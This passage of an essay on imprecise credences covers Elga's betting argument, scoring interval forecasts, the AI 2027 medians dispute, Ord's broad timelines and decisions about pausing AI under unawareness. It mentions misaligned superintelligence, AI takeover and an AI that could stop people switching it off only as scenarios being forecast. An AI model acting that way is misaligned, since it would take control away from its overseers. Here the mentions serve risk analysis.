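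The cautious rule also reproduces the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn, whereas maximality allows those choices without requiring them. But Elga notes that the cautious rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. Suppose someone offers Ben a bet on White's coin that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before he looks at the coin, the bet is worth $1 to him under every distribution. After he looks, its worst expected value is −$7.80 if he sees "X" and −$3.40 if he sees "not X", so he would refuse it in either case. If he can't commit beforehand, the rule requires him to pay up to $1 to avoid looking.

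The rule also depends only on the least favourable distribution. Sally would refuse to pay $11 for the $100 ticket because she would expect to lose $1 if H has a 10% chance, even though she would expect to gain $69 if it has an 80% chance.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) defend imprecise credences by arguing that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. In their view, a reasonable rule may permit Sally to refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that people can rank any two goods. Someone who can't say whether she would rather be a doctor or a musician may make a series of choices that leaves her worse off than a committed doctor or musician. This gives her a reason to plan carefully, but it doesn't show that one of the careers must be better.

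This reply seems right about what Elga's bets can prove. They show that people with imprecise credences need to plan ahead and keep to their plans, and Elga is right that maximality doesn't explain why they should. It would be strange to conclude from this that the evidence about rain, or about AI, must support a particular number, but people still do. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum accepts Elga's view in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a post that links to his paper. The contributor then sets aside an argument that impartial altruists have no grounds for preferring any action to any other, because that argument relies on imprecise credences.

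Maximality often permits several options. DiGiovanni suggests in *Should you go with your best guess?* that people can then choose for reasons other than expected value, such as moral duties. This is sensible advice for someone who has such reasons, but it doesn't help Sally, who cares only about money.

### Grading an interval

Forecasts given as ranges are also hard to score. Suppose Ben says "10% to 70%" and we want to calculate his Brier penalty. The table shows three ways to do this. The number before the slash is the penalty if the event happens, and the number after it is the penalty if it doesn't.

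| Report | Score the midpoint | Score the best number in the range | Score the worst number in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 / 0.16 | 0.36 / 0.16 | 0.36 / 0.16 |
| 10% to 70% | 0.36 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.49 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

If the evaluator scores the midpoint of Ben's range, he gets the same score as if he had said "40%", so the width of his range has no effect. If she scores the best number in the range, everyone can avoid a penalty by reporting 0% to 100%. If she scores the worst number, Ben would score better by saying "40%", whatever happens. She could penalize width, but then someone has to decide how much accuracy a narrower range is worth, and forecasters might choose the width that scores best instead of reporting what they believe.

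Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that this problem has no general solution, because no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities (reported in Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler 2016, *Scoring Imprecise Credences*). Joyce holds both that credences are rational because of how close they are to the truth and that they should sometimes be imprecise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the result to argue that he can't consistently hold both views.

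Joyce's defenders could give up the first claim and say that respecting the evidence matters as well as accuracy. They could also deny that every pair of forecasts has to be ranked by a single number, since they already deny that people have to rank every pair of claims. Either reply makes the position consistent but doesn't help someone running a forecasting tournament. If the prizes depend on Brier scores, participants with imprecise credences have to enter a single number, and the organisers can't tell them apart from people whose credence is exactly that number.

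An evaluator can still roughly check forecasts given as ranges. If a forecaster says "0 to 9%" about several hundred unrelated events and a fifth of them happen, her ranges were too low. This check can detect ranges that are too narrow but not ones that are needlessly wide, because someone who always says "0 to 100%" will always pass.

### Where the interval ends

If a single number is arbitrary, an interval might seem even more so, because it has two endpoints to justify. Carr asks what evidence about the stranger's bag could justify a credence of 0.2 to 0.8 instead of 0.2 to 0.80001. She considers three answers.

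The first is that both intervals are reasonable. But then a defender of precise credences can say the same of several precise credences, and the argument from arbitrariness no longer favours intervals. Elga's view already allows this, since he requires people to have a precise credence but doesn't claim that the evidence always determines which one.

People could instead set their credence to the whole interval from 0 to 1 whenever they don't know the objective chance. Carr replies that we almost never know objective chances, so nearly all our credences would run from 0 to 1, and we could hardly ever think one thing more likely than another.

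The third answer is that the ends of the range are vague. Ben might be unable to say whether 70% is inside his range or just outside it. Carr thinks the natural way to represent this is to give some probabilities more weight than others, with the weights fading towards the ends. But then Ben can use the weighted average to make decisions. In her view, the weights are just his credences about which credence the evidence supports, and imprecise credences are unnecessary because he can have a precise credence while being unsure whether it is the right one.

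DiGiovanni also thinks the ends are vague, but he denies that anyone has to turn that vagueness into weights. A formal model needs exact ends, and choosing them somewhat arbitrarily doesn't make an arbitrary single number just as good. Ben could add that Carr's weights raise the same difficulty. If he weights every number from 10% to 70% equally, his average is 40%, the same as Anna's. But he would need a reason for those weights, and he declined to average because he had none. Carr deliberately doesn't say which precise credence someone in Ben's position should have, though her proposal still requires him to have one, even if he doubts it.

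The exact ends of an interval can matter less than the exact value of a single credence, depending on the decision rule. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the claim Ben is unsure about is true. Anna, whose credence is 40%, must buy it at 39 cents and refuse it at 41, so her decision reverses at a number she may be unable to defend. Ben, whose range is 10% to 70%, uses maximality. He must buy at 9 cents, may buy or refuse between 10 and 70, and must refuse at 71. Moving one end of his range by a few points can make a required or forbidden purchase optional, but it never makes a required purchase forbidden. If he instead judges the ticket by its worst expected value, he must buy at 9 cents and refuse at 11, so the exact position of the lower end matters as much to him as the 40% does to Anna.

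## The dispute over medians in the AI 2027 forecast

People who build numerical models of AI progress have to use judgement to choose the inputs for which there are no data. DiGiovanni thinks many of these judgements should be ranges. He argued the point with other forecasters in an online discussion of AI 2027, one of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI.

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others tell a detailed story in which AI progress accelerates until a misaligned superintelligence exists by the end of 2027. In a summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they call the story their best guess, informed by extrapolated trends, war games, expert comments, experience at OpenAI, and earlier forecasts that had turned out well.

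The writers of *AI 2027* didn't think events would probably move as fast as their scenario depicts. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) explains that they wrote it by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, which gives a different date from the median. Suppose a project has five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking ten. The most plausible next step always takes four months, so the story lasts 20 months. But there is only an 8% chance that all five steps take four months, and the median for the whole project is 32 months.

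A separate forecast estimated when the first "superhuman coder", an AI better at programming than the best human engineers, would arrive. Its contributors gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033, although the most likely year was about 2027. They started from METR's time-horizon trend but also had to judge whether the doubling time would shrink as AI progressed. One reader complained that the assumption about doubling time largely determined the medians and appeared only in a table. The contributors denied hiding it but accepted that it deserved more prominence.

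An invented calculation shows why such an assumption matters. The first doubling takes five months, and the forecaster has to choose how much faster each later one is and how many doublings are needed:

| Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Seven doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 35 months | 100 months |
| 5% less | 30 months | 64 months |
| 10% less | 26 months | 44 months |
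| 15% less | 23 months | 32 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even an unlimited number of doublings would take no more than 50 months. The past trend helps to assess the first row, since METR found that a constant doubling time fitted its early data well. It is much weaker evidence about how growth will change once AI systems do most of the research, and no evidence about how many doublings are enough.

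### Forty or fifty

DiGiovanni accepts that forecasts based partly on intuition can be useful. But he objects that people's intuitions about unprecedented events have had little feedback to correct them, and that well-informed people still disagree about advanced AI. He therefore doubts that anyone's intuition can determine the inputs of such a model very precisely. Widening the distribution around an input doesn't address this, because the wider distribution still has a definite centre.

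DiGiovanni describes a modeller who wonders whether the right median for some quantity is 40 or 50. She may have no reason to prefer either, or she may have reasons on both sides and not know which are stronger. He would keep every median from 40 to 50, since compromising on 45 would only replace one unsupported number with another.

Some dates are still more acceptable than others. DiGiovanni thinks he has reason to reject 2060 as a median for AGI in favour of 2030, because AI progress looks too fast for 2060. He says he trusts this impression only because he has studied the research and seen cautious projections. A newcomer who just felt that 2060 was too far away wouldn't have enough justification.

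Another participant replied that DiGiovanni was really objecting to probabilistic beliefs about unprecedented events in general. The participant argued that events can be more or less unprecedented and that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly novel ones, but allowed that AI might be the most unprecedented event anyone has tried to forecast. DiGiovanni answered that he wants beliefs to be probabilistic but imprecise, with the imprecision growing continuously as events become less like anything seen before.

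DiGiovanni's rule seems sensible for METR's trend. Someone forecasting the next six months could use a narrow range of medians, and a wider one for ten years ahead. The rule is harder to apply to an AI system's aims, because people disagree about which changes take a system far from precedent. The rule needs a measure of that distance, and choosing one raises the reference class problem again.

One of the forecast's authors agreed that nobody could determine the inputs precisely, but thought the work was still valuable because it offered new frameworks for thinking about AI progress and explained the authors' beliefs more openly than an argument without numbers would have. DiGiovanni welcomed the openness, but thought that if the authors' beliefs ought to be imprecise, a quantitative forecast with imprecise inputs would be more open still. He also thought that precise distributions used only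 as illustrations could mislead people.

A forecaster who publishes a model also has to consider the drawbacks of using ranges for its inputs. If she multiplies five inputs and each could be anywhere from 40 to 50, the highest product is about three times the lowest. Readers would learn how imprecise the model's answer is, but they would find the forecast harder to score or compare with others. To make this easier, she could publish a version that uses a central value for each input and state which values she chose without a reason.

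### Wide distributions with a centre

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, thinks informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of dates. He recommends "broad timelines", a single distribution spread over many years. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

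Ord thinks a single date is a poor summary of such a distribution. He would rather tell a policymaker that forecasters have "no idea when it will happen" than say "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five. DiGiovanni could agree with that advice, but Ord's distribution is still precise. Like Anna, he assigns a definite probability to every date and uses these probabilities to make decisions.

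For example, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving first. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a quicker project would certainly finish in time but was worth only 75% as much as a successful book, Ord should write the book. For someone whose credence in transformative AI within five years ranges from 10% to 40%, the book keeps between 60% and 90% of its value, so maximality permits either project.

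Ord also suggests that it is reasonable to mix the distributions of three experts who disagree, which gives one wide distribution with one median. DiGiovanni would ask what justifies the weights, and giving each expert one third is another use of the principle of indifference.

### When medians move

According to one of his co-authors, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 by the time the draft was nearly finished. The team kept the original date partly because changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting. A later version of the superhuman coder model gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of such a system by the end of 2027.

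Ord reports that by 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast had moved slightly later. His median was 2030 for an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This milestone is more demanding than a superhuman coder, so part of the shift from 2028 to 2030 comes from the change of milestone. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such a system would arrive by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

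The laws of probability require some movement in the median. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as giving a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Suppose the current term ends in January 2029 without such a system and nobody has learned anything else. The chance of arrival during the next term rises from 35% to 35/72, or about 49%. The median therefore moves from 2030 to just after January 2033, although the forecaster hasn't made a mistake or changed her view of how AI works.

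Under the reflection principle, a change in a forecaster's probabilities would count against her if she could have predicted it. For instance, she might expect another year of ordinary results to lower her probability of AGI by 2035 and expect nothing that might raise it. A revision that comes from changing the model rather than from new evidence is also a warning, because it shows how much the old forecast depended on a modeling choice that someone could have made differently.

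Neither kind of movement proves that a credence should be imprecise, because a credence can be stable or unstable whether or not it is precise. The medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 are better evidence for DiGiovanni's view, since they came from people working on the same forecast at the same time. But the differences might reflect different information or skill, and Ord would treat them as a reason for a wider distribution.

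### What a forecasting record supports

The main empirical argument for precise credences comes from Gregory Lewis, whom *Should you go with your best guess?* quotes at length. Lewis points out that people who answer hard geopolitical questions with exact numbers do better than chance. He thinks a similar process should give people better-than-nothing guesses about which actions do more good.

Lewis gives his average Brier score as about 0.23 and the median forecaster's on the same questions as 0.32 (lower is better). Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, or 0.5 on Brier's original scale. The median forecaster therefore did better than that only if Lewis was using the original scale, as a reader's question made clear.

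DiGiovanni replies that an imprecise forecast isn't a random guess. If someone says "10% to 70%" and an interviewer forces her to pick a number, that number may be arbitrary, but her forecast was the range. A record of beating chance shows that precise forecasts contain information, but not that they contain more than suitable ranges would.

An evaluator could test how much precision is useful, at least in one field, by rounding the forecasts in a forecaster's record and checking whether the scores get worse. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rounding them to the nearest ten percentage points adds only about 0.0008 to her average Brier penalty. She would need about 2,000 questions for her original forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the rounded versions. To show that rounding to the nearest percentage point also loses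 information, she would need about 200,000.

Nobody can run this test on takeovers by advanced AI, and DiGiovanni thinks any judgement of how far the geopolitics results carry over should itself be imprecise. He adds that decisions about the far future can depend on differences in the third decimal place or beyond, where errors easily outweigh any information.

One critic objects that this reasoning would also undermine ordinary forecasting. Superforecasters' results up to 2025 provide no direct evidence about their accuracy in 2027, but people sensibly rely on them. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. A good record supports fairly precise forecasts of next year's elections, because they will resemble past elections in many ways that matter, but it supports less precise forecasts of a civilisation transformed by superintelligence.

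This seems the better position, but it doesn't settle how wide a forecaster's range should be. Lewis is right that a record in one field provides some evidence about another, so a forecaster can't justify a range of 0 to 1 just by saying that the new case is different. But as DiGiovanni points out, the forecaster can't determine from that record whether "5%" should widen to "4% to 6%" or "0.1% to 40%".

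### Pausing AI

DiGiovanni's main example is a campaign to pause AI development. A pause might give researchers time to make AI systems safer and give institutions time to prepare. But it might come too early, when the systems available for study are too different from the dangerous ones. Computing power could also accumulate during the pause and make progress more abrupt afterwards, or careful developers might obey while reckless ones catch up. DiGiovanni imagines someone who has thought about this for a long time and still can't say whether a pause would reduce the risk, although she doesn't find the two sides equally plausible. He isn't certain this is the right response to the evidence.

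Suppose her representor contains two distributions, both of which put the risk of catastrophe at 10% without a pause. A pause would cut the risk to 7% under one distribution and raise it to 11% under the other. Maximality permits her to support or oppose the pause, because neither choice is better under both distributions.

With a precise credence, she would weight the two distributions. A pause does three points of good under the first and one point of harm under the second, so she would favour it if she gave the first more than a quarter of the weight. The table shows what happens at exactly a quarter as the evidence for a pause improves:

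| Evidence for a pause | Risk with a pause, first distribution | Risk with a pause, second distribution | Weighted average | What maximality permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7% | 11% | 10% | Either choice |
| Slightly better | 6.9% | 10.9% | 9.9% | Either choice |
| Much better | 6% | 9.8% | 8.9% | Only the pause |

Someone with a precise credence who was exactly undecided needs only slightly better evidence to decide. That evidence changes both distributions in the representor but not what maximality permits. DiGiovanni's example is an open letter supporting a pause, whose signatures rise from about 34,000 to 40,000.

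The critic who defended ordinary forecasting thinks he would learn something from the extra signatures if there were more than he expected. He might still waver, but only because each further minute of thought changes his credence more than the signatures do. This is a plausible account of many people's feelings about a pause, and it doesn't require imprecise credences, but it doesn't tell people which credence to settle on when they stop thinking.

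If DiGiovanni is right, some research on a pause would also have little practical value. Suppose a study measured one effect of a pause to within half a percentage point but did not reduce the larger uncertainties. A pause would probably still help under one of the two distributions but not the other, and the person would be no closer to a decision.

Magnus Vinding objects that maximality gives too much power to outliers. If a thousand distributions favour a pause and one opposes it, maximality still leaves the choice open. Vinding proposes measuring how strongly the evidence supports an option. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. His essay shared second place in the 2026 Cluelessness Critiques Competition, which invited replies to DiGiovanni's arguments (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*).

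In the pause example, the midpoints are 9% and 10%, and the half-widths are two points and zero. The formula gives 0.5 in favour of a pause; a result above 1 would mean that the ranges don't overlap. But raising the top of the pause's range from 11% to 13% lowers the result to zero. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that anyone could locate the ends of a real range well enough to use such a formula. Vinding's measure avoids an all-or-nothing verdict, but its result depends more on the exact ends of the range.

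### Considerations that nobody has thought of

The two distributions in the pause example cover only the effects that somebody has listed. DiGiovanni uses "unawareness" to mean not having thought of some relevant possibilities, or having thought of them only vaguely. The vague kind is easy to overlook. For example, forecasters commonly list "misaligned AI systems take over" as a possibility, but it describes a wide variety of futures, and a forecaster may have no idea how a pause would affect which one happens.

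In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) builds on this in an argument about people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant. To prefer one action on those grounds, he argues, they need reason to expect that a version of themselves who could add up all the consequences would rate it higher. If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason. He thinks they lack one in every choice they face, so concern for total consequences can't guide them, though other values such as honesty and compassion still can.

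Part of his evidence is a history of discoveries that reversed people's views about what would help. For example, methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems might reduce the danger from each system but also speed up the race to build them. If such reversals have been common, more will probably follow.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unlisted effects cancel out on average just because nobody knows their direction. Not knowing the direction is different from having reason to think the two directions exactly balance. If unlisted effects could change the result of a pause by up to two percentage points either way, the risk under the second distribution in the last row of the table would range from 7.8% to 11.8%, and maximality would no longer require a pause.

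The argument is strongest for comparisons of total consequences over the whole future. It is weaker against a forecast that a single event will happen by a certain date, such as a takeover by 2070, because most distant consequences don't affect whether that event happens. Unlisted ways that a takeover could happen or be prevented still widen the credence.

The competition drew 76 essays. Its three judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni, said their minds hadn't changed significantly, and they withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. Elliott Thornley won first place with an essay arguing that even someone with imprecise credences can rule out many actions.

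His argument can be applied to the pause. Add a half-measure, such as a pause in one country, with a risk of 9.5% under the first distribution and 10.8% under the second:

| Option | Risk, first distribution | Risk, second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 7% | 11% |
| No pause | 10% | 10% |
| Half-measure | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Coin flip between a full pause and no pause | 8.5% | 10.5% |

Maximality permits the half-measure if only the first three options are available, because neither of the others beats it under both distributions. But the coin flip does beat it under both, so Thornley would reject the half-measure, which is never the best option, and choose something that is best under at least one distribution.

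Clifton liked the argument but thought being best under one distribution was very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution but terrible under another, where leaving to campaign for a pause is better. Thornley's method is useful for ruling out poor compromises, but it doesn't determine whether to support a full pause or none.

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as unfinished thinking. People often have the relevant facts already and haven't worked out what they imply. Let v be how much better one action currently looks than another, and let R be the expected squared change in that estimate if they kept thinking forever. If they can't predict the direction of the change, the chance that more thought would reverse their preference is at most

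1/(1 + v²/R).

Suppose someone thinks a pause would reduce the risk by one percentage point. If she expects further thought to move her estimate by about a third of a point (the square root of R), the chance of a reversal is at most 10%. If she expects it to move by two points, the chance is at most 80%.

West compares this to a chess program that searches longer when its choice of best move keeps changing. A commenter objected that chess programs can rely on their rules of thumb because they have learned from huge numbers of games. West replied that the formula holds in any field, but conceded that the estimate of R depends on the field. He expects R to shrink quickly because people tend to think first of the considerations that matter most to them.

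That may be true when someone is choosing between two similar research projects. In a decision about a pause, much of the uncertainty is about facts nobody has, such as how a system that could defeat its operators would behave. West accepts that thinking can't supply missing facts, and regards the remaining uncertainty as ordinary uncertainty that a precise credence can represent. DiGiovanni's question about which precise credence to choose still has to be answered.

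A third reply is that people reduce their unawareness by acting. *The Learning Trap*, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote and a software engineer submitted with a disclosure, neither won nor made the shortlist, but its central model is relevant to AI. An agent can stay with a familiar option worth 1 per period or explore an unfamiliar one, which is worth 2 per period with probability p. Otherwise, she loses 50 once and returns to the familiar option.

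Over 500 periods, exploring is better on average if p is above about 9%. An agent whose credence ranges from 15% to 90% should explore, because exploring is better on every distribution in her representor. DiGiovanni replied that nobody knows how many periods there will be, and that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could reverse the verdict.

The assumption that the agent can go back matters even more for AI. If a bad result ends everything at once, exploring has a positive expected value only when p is above 50%, however many periods remain, so the agent's range of 15% to 90% no longer determines whether to explore. The model justifies experiments with systems that people can still switch off, but not building a system that could prevent people from switching it off.
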